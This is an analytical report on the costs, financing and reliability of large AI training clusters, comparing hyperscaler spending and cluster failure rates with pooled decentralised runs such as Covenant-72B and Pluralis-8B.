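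A cluster of 165,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of Grok 4's size in 100 days. It would cost $6 billion, including buildings, and would need about 0.13 gigawatts at Stargate Abilene's ratio of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Finishing a run five times as large, which is about one year's growth, in the same time would require a cluster costing about $30 billion at the same prices.

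### What the largest firms spend

Amazon could pay for the $6 billion cluster with about ten days of its capital spending. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September 2026, and that its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion. It therefore spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, up from $116 billion in the previous twelve months. The total includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, but most of it goes to the cloud business. Amazon now installs about 6,200 AI chips a day.

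Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) compiles quarterly figures from the companies' reports. The Microsoft figure for the quarter comes from *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, and Meta's cash flow comes from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

| Company | Capital spending, July to September 2026 | Company forecast for 2026 | Free cash flow in the quarter |
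|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The four companies spent $210 billion in three months, 84% more than a year earlier. The combined spending they forecast for 2026 would pay for about 16 gigawatts of AI data centres if it all went to them. Governments have not kept up with companies. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading companies' AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while that of the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold.

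Even the largest companies are now spending more cash than their operations bring in. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. Amazon's and Alphabet's share prices fell after their reports. If investors become less willing to fund this spending, the minimum size of a frontier run will rise more slowly, and smaller holders of computing power will have longer to catch up.

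### True savings and bargaining power

Large firms get some of their financial advantages by using fewer resources for the same work, and others by getting better terms from suppliers. The difference matters for keeping computing power dispersed, because small owners can gain bargaining power by buying together while keeping their chips apart, but may have to run the chips together to use fewer resources.

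**Borrowing.** Alphabet can borrow at a lower interest rate than a new company whose only assets are chips. Its lenders can expect repayment from advertising revenue even if AI disappoints, while the new company's lenders may be left with old chips. On $44 billion, each percentage point of interest costs $440 million in the first year, so two extra points would cost more than the site's electricity. The lower rate is mostly a real saving, because the large borrower is less likely to default, but some of the risk has only moved to Alphabet's shareholders.

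**Leases as security.** A company with weaker credit can borrow if it signs a strong tenant to a lease of several years before it builds. The lender then cares less about the company's finances than about whether the tenant will pay. Fitzgerald describes a broadly similar arrangement for data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Meta has committed to invest about $8 billion, or 20% of the expected $41 billion, and will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Other investors have to provide the remaining $33 billion.

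A lease saves money to the extent that it makes the building less likely to stand empty. But that saving also gives small owners a reason to serve large customers. A lender would probably rather finance 1,000 chips leased to a leading laboratory for five years than 1,000 chips whose owners want to train their own model. Small owners may therefore have to give up control of the chips before they can buy them.

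**Discounts.** Buyers negotiate chip prices privately, and published estimates for NVIDIA's GB200 rack vary by a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives just over $5.6 billion for nearly 2,200 racks, or about $2.5 million each, while Bernstein estimates $3.4 million for the computing hardware in one rack. A 10% discount on the hardware for a gigawatt cluster would be worth $3 billion. For a buyer repaying a loan over four years, that would save as much as cutting the interest rate by four or five percentage points. The discount comes almost entirely from bargaining power, apart from what the seller saves on delivery and support by dealing with one customer.

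**In-house chips.** A very large firm can avoid paying NVIDIA's profit margin by designing its own chips. Amazon says its chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Those savings equal about 4% of its cloud sales and come from general-purpose processors as well as AI chips. Spreading the design cost over millions of chips is a true economy of scale, but part of the $2 billion is profit that NVIDIA no longer receives. Amazon plans to offer its Trainium AI chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, which could give smaller owners some of the benefit.

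Suppliers with more orders than they can fill have good reason to deliver first to customers who commit years ahead. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has signed $1.08 trillion of purchase commitments, future leases and other obligations, some of which run past 2031. Few small buyers could promise anything comparable. Computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, so a chip that arrives six months late has lost about 14% of its value.

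Moving up the queue for chips is an exercise of bargaining power, because it delays another buyer's chips. But firm orders also help suppliers build more factories, which eventually benefits everyone. The Information reports that waits for turbines, cooling, chips and grid connections raise a data centre's cost and reduce its return. Based on Epoch AI's yearly figures, a finished one-gigawatt site that stands idle costs its owner about $660 million a month. Large companies can still face delays, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

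A firm with enough revenue from customers can pay for its next training run without borrowing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta can use its $63 billion of quarterly advertising sales to support its Muse AI until Muse becomes profitable. Advertising revenue also lets Meta survive mistakes that would bankrupt a smaller developer, though it doesn't make chips cheaper.

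Raising money from the public does not have to disperse control either. Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for future investment while preserving its voting structure.

### The cost of a useful chip-hour

A simple example shows how much the cost of borrowing matters to a small owner. Suppose a large firm and a small owner each buy 1,000 H100s at $35,000 per chip, which is what Colossus cost with its servers and network. Each borrows the full $35 million and repays it in equal yearly instalments over four years, when the chips are worth nothing. The yearly payment on a loan of P at interest rate r over n years is

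P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

If the large firm borrows at 6% interest and the small owner at 12%, their payments are $10,100 and $11,500 per chip. Space and upkeep add $2,000 a year per chip, roughly what Epoch AI's building costs imply. Electricity costs 13.5 cents for each hour a chip works, at the industrial price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip-hour is useful if the chip does work that somebody wants. The table compares chips that are useful for 70% of the year with chips useful for 35%.

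| Interest rate | Cost per useful hour at 70% use | Cost per useful hour at 35% use |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.11 | $4.08 |
| 12% | $2.34 | $4.55 |

Doubling the interest rate raises the cost of a useful hour by about 11%, but halving the time the chips are busy nearly doubles it. A large firm with cheap credit and busy chips pays $2.11 for a useful hour, while a small owner with neither pays $4.55. The small owner could make up for the expensive loan by keeping the chips busy 78% of the time. But if they are busy only 35% of the time, even an interest-free loan leaves the cost at $3.64. Governments that want to help small owners might therefore do more good by finding work for their chips than by subsidising their loans.

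Keeping chips busy is a real saving, and it is easier for large firms because they can share chips among many customers and use quiet hours for research. A small owner can get much of the same benefit by renting out idle chips to a company that pools work from many customers, but that company then decides what the chips do.

### Renting, and chips already paid for

A developer can train a frontier model without owning a cluster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which would have cost perhaps $60 billion to $80 billion to build, but it reportedly spent only $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. At that price, renting enough computing power for the run would cost about a twelfth of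 the $6 billion needed to buy the cluster.

A consortium of universities or a medium-sized country could raise half a billion dollars, but it might struggle to rent 165,000 chips for only 100 days. The provider would then have to find another customer, and a provider who has borrowed against its leases will usually want a tenant who can commit for years. Epoch AI also estimates that rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and attributes this mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reports that even Alphabet expected modest pressure on its profit margins, because it was renting more expensive capacity from other providers to supplement its own data centres.

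Small owners are in a stronger position if they have already paid for their chips, because running them then adds only the cost of electricity and upkeep. At the household price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses 27 cents of electricity an hour, about an eighth of the large firm's full cost. This could even make up for the inefficiency of training over slow links. If 37,500 owners pooled their eight-chip servers with a 7.8-fold penalty, the electricity to match one chip-hour of training at a single site would cost them about $2.11. The large firm pays the same in the example, but the pool would also have to cover upkeep, and the true penalty may be higher.

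But a chip that is already paid for can still earn rent. If an owner could rent it out for $2 an hour, each hour spent on the pool's model costs the owner $2 of lost income as well as the electricity. With a 7.8-fold penalty, the members would together give up almost $16 of rent for each chip-hour's worth of training. The pool is cheap only if nobody else wants to rent its members' chips, perhaps because the chips are old or poorly connected, or if the members care enough about the model to forgo the rent.

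## Operating skill: keeping a large run alive

An owner pays for a chip-hour whether or not the training run is making progress. In ordinary training, one failed chip stops all the others, because every copy of the model must take part in each synchronisation. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time spent on useful training steps. It ranges from 77% to 97% in the large pretraining runs that operators have described since 2025. If a run like Grok 4's costs $490 million at 97% goodput, it would cost $617 million at 77%.

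### Failures per chip and per cluster

Suppose that chips fail independently and that any failure stops the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives the resulting rule:

time between failures of the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips.

If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure about every three and a half minutes, while a single server with eight chips has one about every six and a half weeks. Links between chips fail too. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose its first link within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

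One failure per chip-year is a pessimistic assumption. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* converts this to one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or nearly six chip-years. Three newer reports allow the same calculation. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta with about 32,000 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 chips, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the new laboratory's first open-weight model.

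| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-years per interruption | Same rate with 150,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | Every 20 minutes |
| Meta's recurring job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 | Every 33 minutes |
| Korean cluster | 504 | 3.2 days | 4.5 | Every 16 minutes |
| Reflection's Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 3.3 | Every 12 minutes |

The operators count interruptions differently, and some totals include software bugs, so the differences between the rows may not mean much. The rule may also underestimate how often large clusters fail. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips, whereas using the rule to scale up the rate from their 32,000-chip job gives one every 50 minutes.

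### Getting a cluster to work

Failures begin before training starts. *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how Imbue, a small AI company, set up 4,088 H100s in 511 machines. About a tenth of the machines failed to boot, and around a quarter needed their internal cables reseated. A design error had split the network into eight unconnected parts, and gaps between the switches let hot air flow back to the front of the racks. The cluster had over 12,000 connections, and one flaky one could slow the entire run.

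Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of machines with the newest hardware break every week, but these are mostly the same few machines, which keep breaking until someone fixes them properly. Lablup found the same pattern in Korea, where three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Much of the early work is therefore finding out which machines are reliable.

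### Checkpoints, restarts and spares

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters, the running averages used to update them, and the run's position in the training text. After a failure, the chips reload the last checkpoint and repeat whatever they had done since. Saving too often wastes time on saving, but saving too rarely means repeating more work. Epoch AI expresses the share of time lost as

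L(t) = c/t + gλt/2.

Here t is the time between checkpoints, c is the time each one takes, g is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate per chip. The second term contains t/2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/(gλ)), where it equals √(2cgλ). For Llama 3, with checkpoints that took about 2.5 seconds, the best interval was about four minutes and the loss was 2.1%. With 150,000 chips and the same checkpoint time, the interval would shrink to 76 seconds and the loss would rise to 6.4%.

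Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs, because chips can store copies of each other's data in memory and avoid slow storage systems. Such fast checkpoints are already practical. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports saving one at every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

But the formula leaves out restart time, which turned out to be the larger problem at Meta. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting about 98,000 chips took up to 10 minutes. The chips had to set up their connections again, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step could then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and restarting takes 10 minutes, only 44% of the time is left for training. The loss from checkpoints grows with the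 square root of the number of chips, but the loss from restarts grows at least linearly.

A cluster can also take a while to get back to full speed. Reflection's run typically reached its first new step 9.7 minutes after a failure, but needed 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it fully recovered. Goodput over the whole 21.9 days was 77.0%, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. The engineers relaunched the run with all their accumulated fixes for the last fifth of the steps, and goodput rose to 92.3%.

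Larger clusters have done better. ByteDance reached 97% over three months with 9,600 chips, and Meta reached 95 to 97% on a 32,000-chip job. Some of the gap may come from Reflection's newer hardware and from different definitions of useful time. Still, at these sizes the operator's experience seems to matter more than the number of chips.

Spare machines shorten the search for a replacement. Without them, the search can take Meta up to five minutes. Imbue recommends having 10 to 20% more machines than a run needs. Reflection leaves two of the 18 servers in each rack out of the main job and gives them less urgent work until the main job needs them. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million chips could manage with less than 0.4% of its machines in reserve, even if each replacement took a day. Spares are therefore probably cheaper for a large operator, which can also find other work for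 them.

### Slow chips and wrong answers

A chip that slows down is harder to deal with than one that fails outright, because it holds back all the others and may produce no error message. An outright failure usually produces one within about a minute. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips in which 59% of large jobs were slowed this way and took 35% longer on average. Salpekar and colleagues find the slow chip by measuring how long each chip spends exchanging data with the others. Fast chips reach each exchange early and wait, so the chip that spends the least time there is usually the one that arrived last.

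Sometimes a job hangs. The other chips then wait for a timer to expire, which can take 30 to 60 minutes, and engineers still have to find the machine responsible. ByteDance's engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a hang by hand. Wan and colleagues now remove a whole group of suspect machines and look for the exact cause later, because leaving a few healthy machines idle wastes much less computing time than leaving the whole cluster idle.

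The hardest faults to find are those in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error. Synchronisation then spreads the error to every copy of the model. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training Gemini. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults, some of them silent, to seven machines. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

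To catch such machines, Meta runs identical training steps on them several times, with all sources of random variation switched off, and looks for results that differ. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation: it flags suspicious updates and recomputes the last step. The paper tests this on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, far below frontier size.

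A large operator gets more practice with rare faults. At the rate in Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical faults would interrupt a run about once every two days. An owner of 63 servers would see one about every four months.

### Splitting a run so that its parts fail separately

An operator can also divide a cluster into groups, so that a failure stops only one of them. Google DeepMind simulated this for Decoupled DiLoCo, calling the independent groups learners. The table compares the learners' goodput with that of two ordinary runs, one rigid and one elastic. The rigid run stops completely at every failure, while the elastic run pauses briefly and continues without the failed chip's group.

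| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid run | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic run | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

When 2.4 million chips are split among 16 learners, each learner has 150,000 chips. The whole cluster's goodput is then 86%, close to the 88% of a single elastic run on 150,000 chips, so splitting the cluster makes it roughly as reliable as one of its parts.

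The exact percentages depend on strong assumptions. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team assumed one failure per chip-year, which they call aggressive, and chose the numbers of chips arbitrarily. The simulation also assumes that all chips run at a constant speed and that reorganising the cluster takes tens of seconds. The team's real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. In the simulation, the rigid run with 150,000 chips fails every three and a half minutes and loses 28% of its time, or only about a minute per failure. With restarts as slow as Meta's, it would hardly train at all. The simulation therefore uses a pessimistic failure rate and an optimistic recovery time.

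Meta has tested a more conservative version on real hardware. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 H100s in four buildings into 12 groups of 8,192. The groups still synchronise at every step, but if one fails, the other eleven continue without it. Once the failed group is ready, it copies the current parameters from a healthy one and rejoins. The team calculates that this raises the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. The 80% figure assumes each failure stalls the whole cluster for three minutes, which seems to depend on two fixes the team had not yet tested at full scale. The stalls it measured add up to nearly five minutes per failure, which would make the share about 72%.

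A tightly coupled cluster therefore has a diseconomy of scale, because each added chip is another whose failure can stop the rest. Scattered owners start with an advantage, since a loosely coupled pool can lose as few as eight chips when an eight-chip server fails. But a large firm can remove much of its disadvantage by dividing its cluster into groups, without sharing ownership or control. The groups remain large because each needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, which is why Meta settled on 10 to 20 of them.

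### Buying or copying the skill

Developing the skill to prevent and repair failures is largely a fixed cost, since software that detects a faulty chip costs about as much to write for 5,000 chips as for 500,000. On a run the size of Grok 4's, raising goodput from 77% to 97% saves about $127 million. The same improvement saves $1.3 million on a run that costs $5 million at the higher goodput, which would pay for only a few engineers. Small operators therefore need to get most of the skill from someone else.

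Much of the software and know-how for keeping a large run alive is free. Reflection based its training software on NVIDIA's open Megatron-LM, and Imbue has released many of the scripts it uses to check its machines. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, teaches the subject in a course from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and publishes the code. He describes a job on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer that stopped producing output after 37 steps one evening in May 2026. After 30 minutes, the software stopped the job, replaced one machine on a guess and started again, with nobody watching.

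Automation can improve quickly, too. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. Between March and July 2025, the average time to resume after an interruption fell from two and a half hours to under 10 minutes, and the share of hardware failures that software resolved by itself rose from 43% to 98%. *Leto* (2026) reports that 22.7% of the failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs needed only a restart on the same machines. But Lablup's automatic retries succeeded in only four of the 12 cases it studied (33%), compared with 12.5% for manual recovery.

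Small operators can also pool their experts. Five organisations, including the model's developer and the suppliers of the chips and storage, monitored the Korean cluster together. They traced a storage problem that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Lablup doubts that any of the five could have isolated it alone.

Cloud companies sell some of this expertise as a service. Futurum Group's *Databricks AI's GPU Reliability Push Exposes Hidden Risks for Large-Scale Training* describes the health checks Databricks runs on its customers' chips and network. But customers who rent still need skilled staff. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) draw on two years of managing such fleets for NVIDIA and warn that hyperscalers market their capacity as uniform when the machines differ.

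Engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Meta's paper has 23 authors, two of whom now list other employers, including Thinking Machines, a rival laboratory. Such moves help well-funded newcomers more than small owners, who would struggle to match the salaries.

Experience with the largest clusters spreads less easily, because few people can get it. Even Meta could run its full-scale test only once, and its engineers had to wait until 100,000 chips were free again to confirm their fixes. They found some problems beforehand by emulating the cluster on ordinary processors. The emulation exposed a nine-second delay in the procedure that decides which groups are healthy, and they cut it to 0.7 seconds before the real chips arrived. A newcomer could do the same, but emulation can't reveal faults in the code that runs on the AI chips.

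## Runs pooled from many contributors

Since late 2024, several companies have trained language models on chips that belong to many owners and exchange data over the internet. The largest of these runs used about a thousandth as much computation as xAI used to train Grok 4.

### INTELLECT and Consilience

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 nodes of eight H100s each, and approved the contributors itself. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so the chips spent 82% of their time training. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model that took a similar amount of compute and was released around the same time. Pooling therefore doesn't seem to have wasted much of the compute.

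For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect switched to reinforcement learning, which tolerates slow network connections far better than pretraining does. The company used answers from more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had pretrained.

Although Prime Intellect specialised in pooled training, it then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in one central cluster. Epoch AI thinks its success will help make larger pooled runs possible.

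Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the company Nous Research, also used approved contributors. Its nodes send their larger changes first, much as in SparseLoCo. The first run used 1.2 trillion tokens and about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. But when Lidin and colleagues tested the resulting model, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing would earn 25%. It also did worse on all seven of their tests than Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with less than a third of the compute. The data, the method or unfinished training could explain these results, which also come from a rival of Nous. Still, the size of a pooled run is a poor guide to the quality of the model.

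### How Covenant-72B worked

In March 2026 the company Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the right hardware could join the run without approval through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run. Up to 20 could contribute to each update, and the average was 16.9.

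Each peer held a complete copy of the model and trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, before exchanging its changes with the others. To shrink the messages, SparseLoCo divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would have taken 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time training.

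Even after compression, each peer's message was about 2 gigabytes, and every peer had to download messages from up to 19 others. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 Mb/s, which normally means megabits per second. At that speed the download would take ten minutes, but they measured 70 seconds. That makes more sense if they meant megabytes per second, in which case a peer needed a connection of about 4 Gbps.

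An open run also has to deal with contributors who cheat or make mistakes. Covenant AI used a scoring system called Gauntlet, in which a validator program applied a peer's changes to the model and checked whether they lowered the loss on a small sample of text. To save time, the validator tested only some peers in each round and kept a running ranking of all of them. It also compared how much the changes improved the model on the text assigned to that peer and on other text. If the improvement was greater on the other text, the peer had probably copied somebody else's work, and it received a negative score. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single peer could dominate the update.

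On average, 24.4 peers submitted changes in each round, and nearly a third of the submissions never reached the model. Some of this surplus was deliberate, so that new peers could step in when others left. But a firm that trusts its own chips doesn't have to pay for work it discards.

Low participation also disrupted the training schedule. Developers normally plan how to reduce the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters, over a run. With fewer peers than expected, each round covered less text, so the run needed more steps to reach its target. Covenant AI therefore kept the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps, about a week, before letting it fall again. The team had planned to train on at least 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, and ended slightly below that.

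### The price of joining

Each Covenant-72B peer was expected to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. A GB200 rack, which holds 72 chips of the same generation, costs $2.5 million to $3.4 million. At that rate, eight chips and their share of the rack cost about $280,000 to $380,000.

A contributor could also rent the chips. The run had about 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, or three months in total. If a B200, which is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, also costs 2.3 times as much to rent, and an H100 costs $2 an hour, eight B200s cost about $80,000 for the whole run. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), from a company that sells blockchain services, describes the contributors as "anonymous miners on home internet connections". Some of them may have been anonymous, but few homes have a B200 server or a 4 Gbps connection, so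 the typical contributor was more likely a small company or somebody renting space in a data centre.

At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, training Covenant-72B would have cost about $470,000. A small developer would probably pay more per FLOP than xAI, but anyone who could afford two or three of the servers could have rented enough computing power for the entire run. So although Covenant-72B is good evidence that strangers can train a model by pooling their computing power, it only weakly supports the claim that pooling lets them train a model that none of them could have paid for alone.

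### Covenant-72B against LLaMA-2-70B

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with earlier pooled models and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The tests are multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and general knowledge, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
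| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beats the earlier pooled models on all seven tests. It beats LLaMA-2-70B on two of them and comes close on several others, though it was trained on a little over half as much text. Its lead on MMLU came from a final training phase that used better data, included practice at following instructions, and raised the score from 62.5 to 67.1 with just over 1% of the tokens.

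The comparison can't show how much pooling reduced quality, because the two models used different data and training recipes. Data sets improved a good deal between 2023 and 2026, which probably gives Covenant-72B an advantage. A fairer test would train the same model on the same text in one cluster. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

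### Pluralis-8B and consumer graphics cards

Covenant-72B's peers needed expensive servers partly because each had to hold the whole model. Pluralis instead divides the model by its layers, so each contributor holds only one piece. After publicly training a 7.5-billion-parameter model in 2025, the company trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 176 people and organisations contributed 330 machines to the run, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

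Passing a token's intermediate results from one piece of the model to the next normally takes 5,120 numbers. Pluralis designed the layers so that everything they add fits into about 51 numbers, and the receiving machine can reconstruct the rest exactly. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, this cuts the message from 671 megabits to about 7, which a 200 Mbps connection can send in 0.03 seconds instead of more than three seconds.

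Machines that held the same piece also had to keep their copies similar. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5% of their parameters while training continued, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. A new machine first spent 400 steps receiving these averages without affecting them, because its downloaded copy was already out of date.

The run continued despite 607 departures by contributors. On one occasion many left together, and the loss took a few thousand steps to recover. Per unit of advertised chip speed, the run processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster training a similar model. Its loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a single cluster, but the reference run used the same compression and occasional averaging, and covered less than half as many steps. The comparison therefore measures the harm done by unreliable machines and connections, but not the full harm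 done by the method.

The hardware needed to join was far cheaper than for Covenant-72B, but an ordinary home computer was still not enough. A machine needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a 200 Mbps download speed and a network round trip of no more than 80 milliseconds. Pluralis admitted about 60 outside machines at a time, and those places filled within two days. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, of which 404 never got in.

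Pluralis therefore had more volunteers than it could use. With more copies of each piece of the model, the copies would have drifted further apart between averaging steps. Coordination also became harder once outsiders joined, because the machines find one another through a shared directory, and lookups in it took nine to ten times as long. Slow links would matter less for larger models, but the number of copies would still be limited.

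### The gap to the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule (6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens). The table compares the pooled pretraining runs with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Tokens | FLOP | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Consilience | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
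| Pluralis-8B | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI also estimated the gap at about a thousandfold. It found that the largest pooled runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years.

The more recent runs don't support that forecast. Covenant-72B was eight times as large as INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, so size grew roughly fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would never close. This trend rests on only two runs, and one large project could change it, but it is evidence against the claim in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) that decentralised networks are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China.

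Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how large pooled training could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run but 4% of Grok 4's. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, but the same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt data centre, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

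Even the Bitcoin figure is far too low for the five-and-a-half-year forecast. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then, more than a thousand times the Bitcoin figure. Pooled training could catch up only if it outgrew both earlier networks by a wide margin or if frontier growth slowed. Epoch AI itself doesn't expect it to catch up this decade.

The starting point is also lower than one of Epoch AI's figures implies. With 20 peers, the settings that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant AI's network give 236 million tokens per round, which works out to about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the largest data centres. Epoch AI puts the network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than those data centres.

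Growth could speed up if contributors brought whole data centres instead of single servers, or if organisers learned to coordinate thousands of peers. Covenant-72B had room for 20 peers. Completing a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days would take about 14,000 peers of the same speed, even if dividing the work so finely did not reduce quality.

Growth could also stall if the rewards lost their value. Contributors earn TAO but pay for chips and electricity in ordinary money, so a fall in TAO's price cuts their income. In April 2026, the price fell from $338 to about $262 in less than a day, after Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor.

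### The Bittensor dispute

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, about a month after announcing its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, alleged in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) that Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's co-founders, controlled the network. Three people jointly hold the keys needed to approve upgrades, but Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets (its parts of the network), taking away the team's power to moderate its own channels, withdrawing support for the subnets' infrastructure, and timing large token sales to put pressure on the company.

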